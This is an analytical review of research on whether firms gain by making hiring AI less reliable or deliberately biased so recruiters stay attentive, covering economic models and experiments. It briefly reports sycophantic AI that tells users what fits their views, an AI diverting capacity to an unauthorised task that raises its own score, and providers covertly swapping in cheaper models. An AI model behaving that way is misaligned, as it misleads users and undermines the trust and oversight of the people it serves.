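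Miller reports Athey's explanation that people try harder when they expect to dislike what happens if their attention slips. In the model, though, the antagonistic AI only avoids reducing the recruiter's effort, and never makes her work harder than she would with no AI. If the suggestion were worse for her than an empty post, she would leave the post open, and the AI would be useless. If its value to her is exactly zero, the same as an empty post, she is indifferent, and the firm's 0.77 depends on her accepting the suggestion anyway. If the suggested applicant is worth 0.05 times as much to her as her favourite, she accepts for certain, and the firm gets 0.76.

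When does a little bias pay? A small shift away from µ = 1 raises her effort in proportion to bE(β − β̄). Each unit of effort is worth α − E to the firm, because her favourite replaces a draw from the AI. Against that, the firm loses 1 − ᾱ whenever it ends up with the biased suggestion instead of its favourite, and the AI's suggestion counts with probability (1 − e)E. Dividing both sides by E gives the condition

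b(β − β̄)(α − E) > (1 − e)(1 − ᾱ), where e = b(1 − Eβ).

A footnote in the working paper has a different right-hand side, (1 − (1 − E)b)(1 − ᾱ)α. It appears to use the recruiter's effort under AI authority, although the footnote concerns human authority, and it contains an extra α that does not follow from the payoffs. The difference hardly matters in the example, where the left-hand side is 0.432 and the right-hand side is 0.083 when derived from the payoffs and 0.079 as printed. Both versions support the main point in the paper's text, that bias is worth introducing if it hurts the agent much more than the principal.

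With the quadratic cost function, the firm's payoff is also convex in µ, so the best amount of bias is either the maximum or none. If a little antagonism would raise the firm's payoff, complete antagonism would raise it further.

Antagonism also removes the reason to make the AI unreliable. With β̄ = 0, the firm's payoff in the example is 0.72 + 0.16E, which rises as E improves. The firm can therefore protect effort through either bias or low reliability, and using one reduces its need for the other.

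The example would be hard for the firm to put into practice, even without the legal and ethical objections to a biased AI. The AI must keep finding applicants whom the firm values at 0.8 and the recruiter values at 0, although the two agree closely about each other's favourites (α = β = 0.9). Such applicants are likely to be rarer when the firm and the recruiter have more similar tastes. Sharing one AI among several recruiters adds another difficulty, because they will not all dislike the same people.

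Miller's example of managers who favour people like themselves avoids some of these difficulties, because the AI there need not be biased in the model's sense. If the firm wants fair hiring, an AI that picks fairly chooses the firm's favourite, and it antagonises the managers because their β is low. The firm therefore doesn't have to accept worse picks from the AI. But the managers put their extra effort into making a case for the people they already wanted, so the firm gets more work from them and still doesn't get fair hiring. Letting the AI overrule them would deal with the bias, but the managers would lose their motivation.

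### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort the possibilities by who decides and by whether the firm wants a technically better AI.

| Type | Who decides | When it suits the firm, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | AI | The AI is nearly perfect and unbiased |
| Augmentation AI | Human | The AI is fairly weak, the human is well aligned, and effort responds little to the AI |
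| Unreliable AI | AI | The AI could be strong, the human is poorly aligned, and effort responds strongly |
| Antagonistic AI | Human | The AI is fairly weak, the human is well aligned, and effort responds strongly |

Only an unreliable or antagonistic AI is deliberately made worse. Miller's examples of augmentation are systems that review and rank loan or job applications without deciding on them. The formulas can produce a case where the firm does best with this arrangement. With α = 0.8, β = 0.6, b = 0.7 and E = 0.3, the firm gets 0.56 from the recruiter alone, 0.57 if the AI has authority and 0.59 if the recruiter has the final say. A higher E would raise the 0.59 further. The recruiter still puts in less effort, but she fails often enough alone that the AI's help makes up for it.

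The entry for unreliable AI is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It describes a poorly aligned human, but Proposition 1 implies that a firm always wants a better AI if α is low enough, which in the quadratic case with b = 1 means any α up to 0.5. "Poorly aligned" can therefore only mean that the AI should have the final decision but the recruiter's choices are still good enough to be worth having. Even then, the firm in the quadratic example prefers no AI to a weakened one. The earlier calculation that favored a slightly useful, degraded AI used α = 0.95, so the label may fit a team with well-aligned staff better than the team the paper describes.

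The types also need different training data. Athey and colleagues suggest that a replacement AI may require repeated experiments, because existing data may not make it reliable enough. An augmentation AI can draw more on records of past human decisions. The firm may skip extensive training for an unreliable AI, while an antagonistic AI could benefit from data about the outcomes the firm's staff dislike.

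As AI improves, the best type can change suddenly. In the antagonistic example, keeping the recruiter in charge of a biased AI is best until E reaches about 0.83. Beyond that, the firm should switch to an unbiased AI and let it decide. A small gain in reliability then reverses both who should decide and the preferred direction of bias. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Demirer and colleagues' model of dividing production between people and AI. While the division of work is fixed, better AI lowers costs smoothly. Once firms can redesign jobs, improvements may change little until they cross a threshold, and then the structure of work changes abruptly.

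### Sharing interests and sharing errors

Whether two people want the same thing does not determine whether they make the same mistakes. α describes only how much the recruiter's favourite candidate is worth to the firm, not whether she can find anyone in the cases where the AI fails.

Suppose an AI with E = 0.75 makes the decisions. A perfectly aligned recruiter who fails in exactly the same cases as the AI adds nothing, however hard she works. A recruiter with α = 0.6 who solves half of the AI's failures adds 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.075. The less aligned recruiter is more useful here because she succeeds in some cases where the AI fails.

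Shared errors also undermine the case for making the AI less reliable. Suppose that, with vacancies ranked from easiest to hardest, the AI can fill the easiest 75% and the recruiter at her best can fill the easiest 70%. If the firm cuts the AI back to 40%, she has a reason to work again, but she can fill only posts that the better AI would have filled anyway, so together they reach 70% at most. No reduction in reliability can benefit the firm when the AI's successes include all of hers. Athey and colleagues' model excludes this case by assuming that her chance of success is the same whether or not the AI has failed.

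An AI trained on the recruiter's own past decisions may share both her interests and her errors. Miller notes that a system trained on data from biased managers will probably learn to copy their bias, and will keep them happy by doing so. Such an AI has a high β but gives the firm little new information. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between shared interests and shared errors. Developers try to align models with users' values, but their training methods also reward agreement with users' views. In both the paper's theoretical analysis and its experiment, an AI that selected information to match a user's hypothesis made the user more confident without bringing her closer to the truth.

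The opposite combination, an algorithm that ranks options differently from the user but makes errors the user can see, can be valuable even when nobody is slacking. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that narrows a list of options before a person chooses from it. In the paper's simplest example, Alice chooses among three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and mistakenly prefers the second-best the other 10%. An algorithm that shows her only the best and the worst raises her success rate to 100%, because she never confuses those two.

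Song and colleagues prove that when only the best option has any value, the most helpful algorithm agrees with the person about that option and ranks all the others in reverse. The least helpful one puts the best option last. Disagreement about the top choice always hurts, and disagreement about the worst options always helps. Disagreement about the options in between tends to help a fairly accurate person if the best option is much more valuable and the two options that change places are far enough apart, but it hurts someone whose judgement is very noisy.

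Their model contains no cost of effort, so the benefit does not come from keeping Alice attentive. A firm whose staff did better with a misaligned AI could therefore misread the result. The improvement might come from the AI making different errors from the staff, not from its antagonism. In that case, the firm should look for an AI that complements its staff and has no reason to make that AI unpleasant or unreliable.

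### A recruiter who would rather be wrong in company

Besides caring whom the AI picks, the recruiter may also care whether it is right. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision-maker who combines an AI's assessment with his own information and then decides. Whatever he decides, he prefers the AI to have been wrong, because he then looks better than the machine if he was right and can share the blame if he was wrong.

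This can make a more accurate AI harmful, as in the following example. An applicant is unsuitable with probability 0.6. The recruiter's own impression is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. Her payoff is 1 if she is right, −1 if she and the AI are both wrong, and −3 if she is wrong after overruling it. The conditions derived by Lagziel and Tsodikovich then give a threshold at an AI accuracy of 75%.

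- If the AI is right 74% of the time, she follows her own impression, except that she rejects an applicant she likes if the AI advises against him. Her decisions are right 80.6% of the time.
- If the AI is right 76% of the time, she copies it in every case. Her decisions are right 76% of the time.

The decision-maker defers to an AI that is less accurate than she is because overruling it exposes her to blame. The firm does not recover the lost accuracy until the AI is more than about 81% accurate.

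The recruiter forms her own impression without effort, then disregards it because she is afraid to act on it. This result independently supports the claim that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions, but the cause here is fear rather than lack of effort. Reminding her to read carefully won't help, because she already has. Lagziel and Tsodikovich point out that someone who can adjust her payoffs can produce whichever behaviour gives the most correct decisions. Here, the firm could keep the better AI if it treated a mistake made alone no more harshly than a shared one.

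### When the AI's own objective is in question

In the 2020 model, the firm can set the AI's objective however it likes. More recent work examines cases where the objective is hard to set or someone else sets it.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The usual approach is to build that ratio into the training objective. They got better results by training the network without the ratio and adjusting its predictions afterwards, even when they judged the results by the weighted objective. This held at every stage of training and in every run. Weighting missed cases heavily pushes the network towards predicting pneumonia, which is right for making the decision but reduces how much the network can improve its score by learning to distinguish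 X-rays that show pneumonia from those that don't.

Gans, a co-author of the 2020 model, generalizes this argument in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which gives conditions under which training on preferences permanently destroys information. Suppose that missing a good applicant costs a firm three times as much as interviewing a bad one. The firm should then interview anyone with more than a 25% chance of being good. An AI that gives accurate probabilities lets the firm apply that cutoff, and change it if the costs change. An AI trained with the costs built in may give similar scores to applicants on either side of the cutoff, and then no later adjustment can separate them.

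For a firm considering an antagonistic AI, this suggests training an accurate, neutral predictor and introducing the bias only in the rule that turns predictions into suggestions. It does not support reducing the AI's accuracy. In Gans's main result, better information can never hurt, because the person who uses it also bears the consequences and can process it without effort. The 2020 result depends on separating the person who uses the information from the party that bears the consequences. Gans allows an exception when a person finds detailed probabilities tiring to use. Building preferences into the AI can then help by simplifying its output, but this is meant to save human effort, whereas an antagonistic AI is meant to elicit more.

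An AI may also serve someone other than the firm. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that an AI's "utility", the objective it maximises, may come from programming or training and can reflect the interests of the company that provides the AI. If a customer cannot see which model handles a request, the provider can save money by using a cheaper one, so the moral hazard is on the provider's side. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, a programming assistant, on complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to a middle level.

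One proposal is to pay the provider for results. In an experiment by Saig and colleagues, the customer wanted the provider to use the best of three older OpenAI models. Output length was a free but crude sign of which model had produced an answer. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. The customer compared a short answer with a reference answer, which cost more than checking length, and paid $0.47 if it did well. The customer's expected benefit was 14% higher than under the best simpler contract.

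This work concerns unreliability that the firm does not want, and it leaves out the effect of AI quality on human effort, so it neither supports nor contradicts the case for degradation. It does weaken one assumption behind that case, that everyone knows E. If the provider switches to a cheaper, worse model without telling anyone, the recruiter is no more attentive than before, and the firm is left with more errors.

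Other models of misaligned AI are about how much to delegate. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an AI divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its own score. The owner can choose how much capacity to hand over but not how the AI divides it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* concludes that trusting an AI with every kind of problem requires nearly perfect alignment, but a significantly misaligned AI can still be the best choice for a particular kind if it is more accurate or has more options available. Neither argument involves making the AI worse to change how people work.

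*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) offers the closest recent support. In its model, workers act one after another, and each can see whether the previous worker worked or shirked, but not whether that worker was a person or an AI. The firm sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays people only if it does. In one version, the firm can program its AI to shirk whenever the worker before it has shirked. The firm prefers this AI to one that always works, and puts it last.

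Suppose a project with two workers and an AI is certain to succeed if everyone works, each shirker halves the chance of success, and the effort of working is equivalent to losing 1 in wages for each person. If the AI always works, the project still has a 50% chance when the second worker shirks, so the firm must pay him 2 to make working worthwhile. If the AI would shirk too, the chance falls to 25%, and a wage of 1.33 is enough. The first worker's wage falls from 1.33 to 1.14 for the same reason. These figures follow from the wage formula that Cheng and colleagues use.

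As in the 2020 model, the firm gains from an AI that can do worse, but here the threat of worse performance is enough and never has to be carried out. Both workers work, so the AI does too, and the firm pays lower wages without losing any output. A recruiter's AI with a low E, however, misses good applicants even when she reads every application.

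## What experiments show about AI quality and human effort

Experiments measure different outcomes. Some measure effort, by timing people or counting their clicks. Others measure reliance, which is how often people follow the AI, or joint accuracy, which is the share of final decisions that are right. The firm usually wants joint accuracy, so an experiment showing that people take less care when the AI is better doesn't by itself show that the firm loses.

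### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua measured all of these outcomes in a 2022 field experiment to test his model. He hired 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform for an hour each and paid them their usual rates, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so he knew which decisions were right, something firms seldom know.

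He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The others had AIs that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and each recruiter's instructions gave her AI's accuracy. The two weaker AIs came from an earlier experiment, in which about 400 software engineers had written algorithms to predict the same test scores. The 85% AI was the best of these algorithms. The 75% AI combined two from the middle of the ranking and had not been made worse on purpose. The nearly perfect AI reported the answer from the survey data.

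Every recruiter judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with her AI, if she had one. After each of these 12, she learned whether she had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which she got no feedback. Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and reports that including them gives consistent results. The recruiter always made the final decision, so the experiment doesn't test giving that authority to the AI.

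The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for the recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

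### Ten points of accuracy that disappeared

According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. But recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision just one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, with a p-value of about 0.5. A gap at least that large would occur about half the time even if the two AIs were equally useful. Based on the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for the 85% AI to a 4-point advantage for the 75% AI.

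The evidence for a real difference comes from the confidence-weighted scale, where the p-value is 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for the recruiters' experience and initial accuracy. On this scale, right decisions score from 6 (no confidence) to 10 (extreme confidence), and wrong decisions score from 5 (no confidence) down to 1 (extreme confidence). Most of the scale therefore reflects confidence. A recruiter can raise her score by feeling surer about decisions she would have got right anyway, which doesn't help a firm that only wants to know whom to interview.

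One AI in the experiment was ten points more accurate than the other, but the decisions made with it were not detectably more accurate. That is a serious warning for a firm about to pay for an upgrade, but it doesn't justify switching to a less accurate AI.

The results for effort are clearer, though they don't quite fit the theory either. In both Dell'Acqua's model and that of Athey and colleagues, a person works hardest with no AI. But recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those without AI, or about 9 seconds longer after the fuller adjustment. They also spent longer than the 85% group, and that difference is highly significant. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent only 1.4 seconds less than those without AI, which could easily be chance, so the experiment found no clear evidence that the better AI crowded out effort.

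Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, such as the applicant's education, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly in how much they opened. The extra time may have gone to thinking harder about the same information, or just to reconciling their own opinion with a recommendation they didn't trust. Bainbridge pointed out that checking computer aids can add to the operator's workload, and in timing data that added work would also look like effort.

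The slowdown shrank during the session, from 12.5 seconds per application in the first half of the scored task to 7.8 in the second. The weaker AI's advantage over no AI in correct decisions stayed at about 3 points in both halves, so there is little sign of the learning described for this group in the abstract. At 20 to 30 seconds each, the 32 applications take 11 to 16 minutes, which is too short to show whether a weaker AI would keep a recruiter attentive through a working week.

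### Why the model predicts a dip

The U-shape in Dell'Acqua's model depends on the assumption that a careful reader is never wrong. Joint accuracy is therefore 100% with either a useless AI or a perfect one, and can only be lower in between.

The recruiters who worked without AI were right 72% of the time. Suppose the model's recruiter is only that good when she reads carefully, that her mistakes are independent of the AI's, and that reading costs her 0.1 as before. She now reads only when the AI leaves her less than 62% sure. Dell'Acqua's formulas then give these predictions:

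| Reliability of the AI | Predicted right decisions | Actual right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 72.3% |
| 59% | 71% | – |
| 75% | 79% | 75.4% |
| 85% | 87% | 74.4% |

The dip remains in a more realistic version of the model, as he said it would, but it is only about a point deep and affects only AIs that are right less than about 64% of the time. Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% improves decisions in the model, however much effort reading takes. Rational effort-saving therefore cannot explain why the real recruiters did not gain from the better AI.

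### Mistakes from overruling the AI

The rates at which recruiters followed the AI help to explain it. Each decision was a yes or a no, so the follow rate, the AI's accuracy and the recruiters' accuracy together fix how often they corrected a mistake and how often they introduced one. For every 100 applications, the published estimates imply roughly the following:

| | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
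| AI right, recruiter followed it | 52 | 67 | 85 |
| AI right, recruiter overruled it | 23 | 18 | 15 |
| AI wrong, recruiter overruled it | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| AI wrong, recruiter followed it | 1 | 7 | 0 |

With the 85% AI, only about 7 of the 26 wrong decisions came from going along with a mistake, the kind of error that the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" suggests. The other 18 or so came from overruling correct advice. Catching every one of the AI's mistakes would therefore have raised the recruiters' accuracy to only about 82%. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI overruled it in about 15 cases out of 100, although they had been told it was almost never wrong and were paid for accuracy.

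The column for the 75% AI warrants more caution. It implies that recruiters who were wrong 28% of the time on their own caught 24 of the AI's 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe. Two judges working independently, with accuracies of 72% and 75%, would agree on 61% of applications, yet these recruiters supposedly agreed with their AI on only 53%. Perhaps the measure of following is narrower than agreement, or the estimates for that group are a little off. The figures for the other two AIs are easier to reconcile.

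Some of the overruling may have been careless. A recruiter who glances at an application for a few seconds and then trusts her impression over the AI is not paying attention, even though she isn't obeying the AI. Her behavior also differs from what the economic models describe. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which treats pay as the remedy, shows that a person may rationally follow an AI less accurate than herself if overruling it takes more effort than it is worth. Most of the errors in the 85% group instead came from people overruling an AI that was more accurate than they were.

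Dell'Acqua tests his explanation statistically. Among recruiters with the 75% and 85% AIs, he uses the random assignment to estimate how following the AI more often affects accuracy. The estimated effect is negative, but it is far from significant for correct decisions and weakly significant (p < 0.10) on the confidence-weighted scale. The estimate is valid only if the assigned AI affects accuracy solely through how often recruiters follow it. This cannot be true here because the two AIs also give advice of different quality.

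He also concludes that the weaker AI's benefits came from experienced recruiters. Those who described themselves as experienced gained 3.1 points from the 75% AI and 1.0 from the 85% AI, while the less experienced gained 0.4 and 2.5. The standard errors of these estimates are about 2 to 4 points, so the pattern could be noise. He also asked recruiters about their experience after the task, so a bad session with the AI might have influenced their answers.

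In a later experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experience was a drawback. The 95 participants judged whether tutors had praised students properly, with advice from versions of GPT-4. People with the AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, and experienced tutors often overrode correct advice. Those who had never tutored followed the advice more consistently and gained more from it. Dell'Acqua similarly found that the nearly perfect AI helped experienced recruiters less than the others. Experience seems to make people more willing to overrule the AI, and whether this helps depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether they can tell.

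### Leaving the recruiters out

If recruiters had accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI, 85% of their decisions would have been right, about ten points better than they managed with either imperfect AI. Jason Collins centres his critique, *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), on this comparison. He observes that recruiters added nothing to the 75% AI, because their corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out, and that they made the 85% AI's results considerably worse. He concludes that firms should stop trying to keep people attentive during simple prediction tasks like this one and remove them from the task.

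Collins was responding to Ethan Mollick's claim, in his book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. The comparison with no AI is wrong. Recruiters with the 85% AI did about two points better than those without AI, although that difference is not significant either.

The best reply is that the experiment left out nearly all the reasons a firm employs a recruiter. The person and the AI judged the same applicants on a single ability that a test had already measured, and the AI's makers had built it from exactly that kind of data. The task involved no tacit knowledge and no legal duty of human review. Dell'Acqua adds that applicants can use online services to tailor a CV to screening software, and a person may be able to spot tailored CVs that the software wrongly accepts.

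This is a good reason to keep the recruiter, but not yet a reason to weaken her AI. If she is there to notice a doctored CV or a problem with night work, the firm needs to know whether she notices more of these with a 75% AI than with an 85% one. The experiment contained no such cases. Recruiters spent longer on each application with the weaker AI, which hints that she might, but they clicked about as often, which hints that she might not. In the cases the experiment did contain, recruiters made the right decision 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one, and the weaker AI added more than 11 seconds of paid time per application. At $40 an hour, that is about $13 for each additional right decision, if the one-point difference is real.

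Collins also questions whether the AI's accuracy caused the differences in behaviour. The instructions said that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", whereas the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that the percentages had no effect and that recruiters responded to the adjectives, if they responded to anything. Dell'Acqua had given them practice rounds to test the AI for themselves, but eight applications are too few to judge its accuracy. On average, the 85% AI would get 6.8 right and the 75% AI would get 6, so most recruiters could not have told the two apart without the description.

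If Collins is right about the wording, the firm has a much less drastic remedy than degrading the AI. It can install the better AI and give its true accuracy percentage without the praise. He would like to see a replication that varies the descriptions independently of the accuracy levels. He guesses that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

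HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary for managers, calls the advantage of the weaker AI "clear and striking", but it does not recommend installing worse systems. It suggests instead showing how uncertain the AI is about borderline cases, or asking people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation. Dell'Acqua also prefers AI designed to keep people engaged over AI that is merely less accurate.

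### People and AI in other experiments

The recruiters' results are fairly typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people without it (Hedges' g = 0.64, in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The analysis covers only task performance, such as joint accuracy, and not effort.

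The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people, as it did with the recruiters (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and illustrate this with a set of experiments by Cabrera and others. People alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. People alone classified images of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 90%.

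A stronger AI raises the standard that the combination has to meet, so the shortfall can grow even as decisions improve. The −0.54 therefore doesn't prove that a strong AI makes decisions worse. The combination's gain over people working alone was larger where the AI was the better performer (g = 0.74). This comparison is between different experiments, and the larger gain may partly reflect tasks at which people were poor, but it gives a firm no reason to weaken its AI.

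Most of those AIs were older prediction systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduces this shortfall to −0.20. AI agents searched for the studies, selected them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are less reliable than those from 2024.

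One objection to both analyses is that experiments rarely give people a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers had conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), rather than slightly worse (g = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

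Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice; g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. No experiment in the set randomly assigned feedback, and Berger and colleagues say that their findings are correlational. The findings still weaken Collins's conclusion a little, since the recruiters got no feedback during the 32 applications that counted, and someone who does the job for months may learn when to overrule the AI. They also suggest that the firm could try feedback before changing the AI's accuracy.

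People can improve on a stronger AI even without being good at the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with two AIs. They got slightly more than a third right alone and 81.7% right in these teams, whereas picking the better AI on the team for each question would have given about 75%. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from what both AIs had said. A large part of people's work was choosing between the AIs when they disagreed, and a recruiter with a single AI has no such disagreement to alert her.

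### Older research on automation and complacency

Human-factors researchers studied how reliability affects attention decades before the economists did. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people watch for failures in an automated system. After about 20 minutes, people whose system was constantly reliable to the same degree detected far fewer failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

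This gives firms little support for making an AI less reliable. The experiment compared constant with varying reliability, so at most it supports using an AI whose reliability varies. It also found the problem only among people who had other work to do at the same time, which *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* later confirmed is typical. The recruiters had one task and finished the scored part before the 20 minutes were up.

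In its review of the field, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. A higher detection rate does not necessarily mean that the person and the system make fewer errors together. Suppose one system fails in 10% of cases and its operator catches 40% of the failures, so that 6% of all cases go wrong. If a second system fails in 30% of cases and its operator catches 70% of the failures, 9% of all cases go wrong. Studies that report only the detection rate therefore cannot show whether better detection outweighs the additional failures.

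Lower reliability does not always improve attention, either. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether people's minds wander more when automation is more reliable, and found no connection. The study had only 16 participants, all volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

People may do worse with an unreliable aid than with no aid, partly because they go on relying on it to save their attention for other tasks. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work by Wickens and Dixon that put the threshold for this harm at a reliability of about 70–75%. The recruiters' weaker AI was at the upper edge of this range and still helped them slightly. A firm that made its AI even less accurate to keep staff vigilant might instead lead them to follow bad advice.

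### Recent experiments that vary the AI's accuracy

Newer experiments give little sign that people do better with a worse AI. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an automated aid became more reliable over the session for one group and less reliable for the other, and participants saw immediately how well they were doing. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust fell in both groups. If participants worked harder as the aid got worse, the extra effort did not make up for the lost accuracy.

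*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reports a similar result from a crowdsourcing task. It compared algorithms with different limits on how often they could fail to supply a right answer that the person had missed. People recovered the right answer more often when the target for such failures was 50% than when it was 70%. This comparison again measures the quality of people's answers and does not show how hard they worked.

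When people in an experiment make better decisions with a less accurate AI, the reason may have nothing to do with effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) randomly assigned people to one of five AI assistants to help them judge which colour of dots was most numerous. Four of the assistants were right 66% of the time and one was right 55% of the time, about as often as a person working alone. The assistants also differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and the 55% assistant's confidence did this almost perfectly. The theory behind the experiment predicts that such an assistant can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one whose confidence is uninformative.

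If the 55% assistant's confidence showed exactly when it was right, a person could accept those answers and use her own judgement for the rest. If she were right on 55% of the remaining questions, she would be right about 80% of the time overall. Someone who always followed a 66% assistant, with no way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, would be right 66% of the time.

Participants in this experiment made their own judgement before they saw the assistant's, so expecting good advice could not lead them to skip the work. *Beyond Accuracy* also set the assistant's accuracy at 66%, partly because people might follow a more accurate one uncritically. That is well below the 85% accuracy of the AI the recruiters used. The advantage the paper predicts for the 55% assistant comes from better information about when to trust the advice. A firm can also seek that information from its most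 accurate AI, and would lose it by adding random errors that carried the same confidence as the right answers.

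## Paying for attention, and testing it with planted errors

In Athey and colleagues' model, the recruiter's wage is fixed, but most employers can also pay for care. If attention were cheap, they would have no reason to weaken an AI. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The human-AI contracting paradox* (2025) that attention gets more expensive as AI improves. When errors are rare, people spend nearly all their effort reviewing correct output, and it takes higher pay to keep them doing it. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may then delay adopting a better AI, leave the AI unchecked and accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

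### What a bonus for correct work costs

The following example, with invented numbers, shows when a firm would do better to buy the less reliable AI. The AI gives a verdict on every application and is wrong with probability p. Checking a verdict costs the recruiter effort worth $1, catches 80% of errors and never overturns a correct verdict. Each uncaught error costs the firm $10,000. The firm can't see whether she checks, but it eventually learns which final verdicts were right and pays her a bonus for each correct one.

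A check changes the outcome only if the AI is wrong and she notices, so it raises her chance of a bonus by 0.8p. The bonus must therefore be at least 1/(0.8p) dollars to offset her $1 of effort, which comes to $50 if the AI errs in 2.5% of cases and about $104 if it errs in 1.2%. The table adds the expected bonus to the cost of the errors that still get through.

| AI's error rate (p) | Firm's cost per application, no checking | Firm's cost per application, bonus for correct verdicts |
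|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50.00 | $259.75 |
| 1.0% | $100.00 | $144.75 |
| 1.2% | $120.00 | $127.92 |
| 2.5% | $250.00 | $99.75 |
| 5.0% | $500.00 | $124.75 |

With the 1.2% AI, the firm does best without checking and loses an average of $120 per application. With the 2.5% AI, it pays for checking and loses only $99.75, so it prefers the AI that makes about twice as many mistakes. If the more accurate AI's error rate were below about 1%, the firm would prefer that one, because its unchecked errors would cost less than $99.75.

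Paid checking is cheapest when the AI errs in exactly 2.5% of cases. A firm whose best AI errs in between 1% and 2.5% of cases would therefore save up to $25 per application by degrading it to 2.5%. A moderate reduction in quality can be the best choice here, whereas in the earlier example with a fixed wage, the firm did best with either no AI or the best one available.

The result is also very wasteful. At p = 1.2%, the firm forgoes a check that costs $1 of effort and prevents an expected loss of $96, because most of the bonus would reward verdicts that the AI had already got right. Of the $103.92 the firm would expect to pay per application, $102.92 would go to those verdicts and only $1 to errors the recruiter caught.

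The illustration assumes that the firm cannot fine her or take the bonus out of her salary. If she already earned several hundred dollars per case, as a specialist doctor or an auditor might, the firm could turn part of that fee into a bonus at no extra cost. The paradox therefore mainly affects cheap, high-volume work, such as screening applications or labelling data.

### How far the result extends

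*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the argument. It defines incentive collapse as the case where the pay a firm needs to sustain checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. In the model, the agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). If her pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs and she doesn't mind risk, the firm must offer expected pay of at least a constant times 1/p to keep her checking. Spot checks don't help, because the AI will have got nearly all the sampled cases right too.

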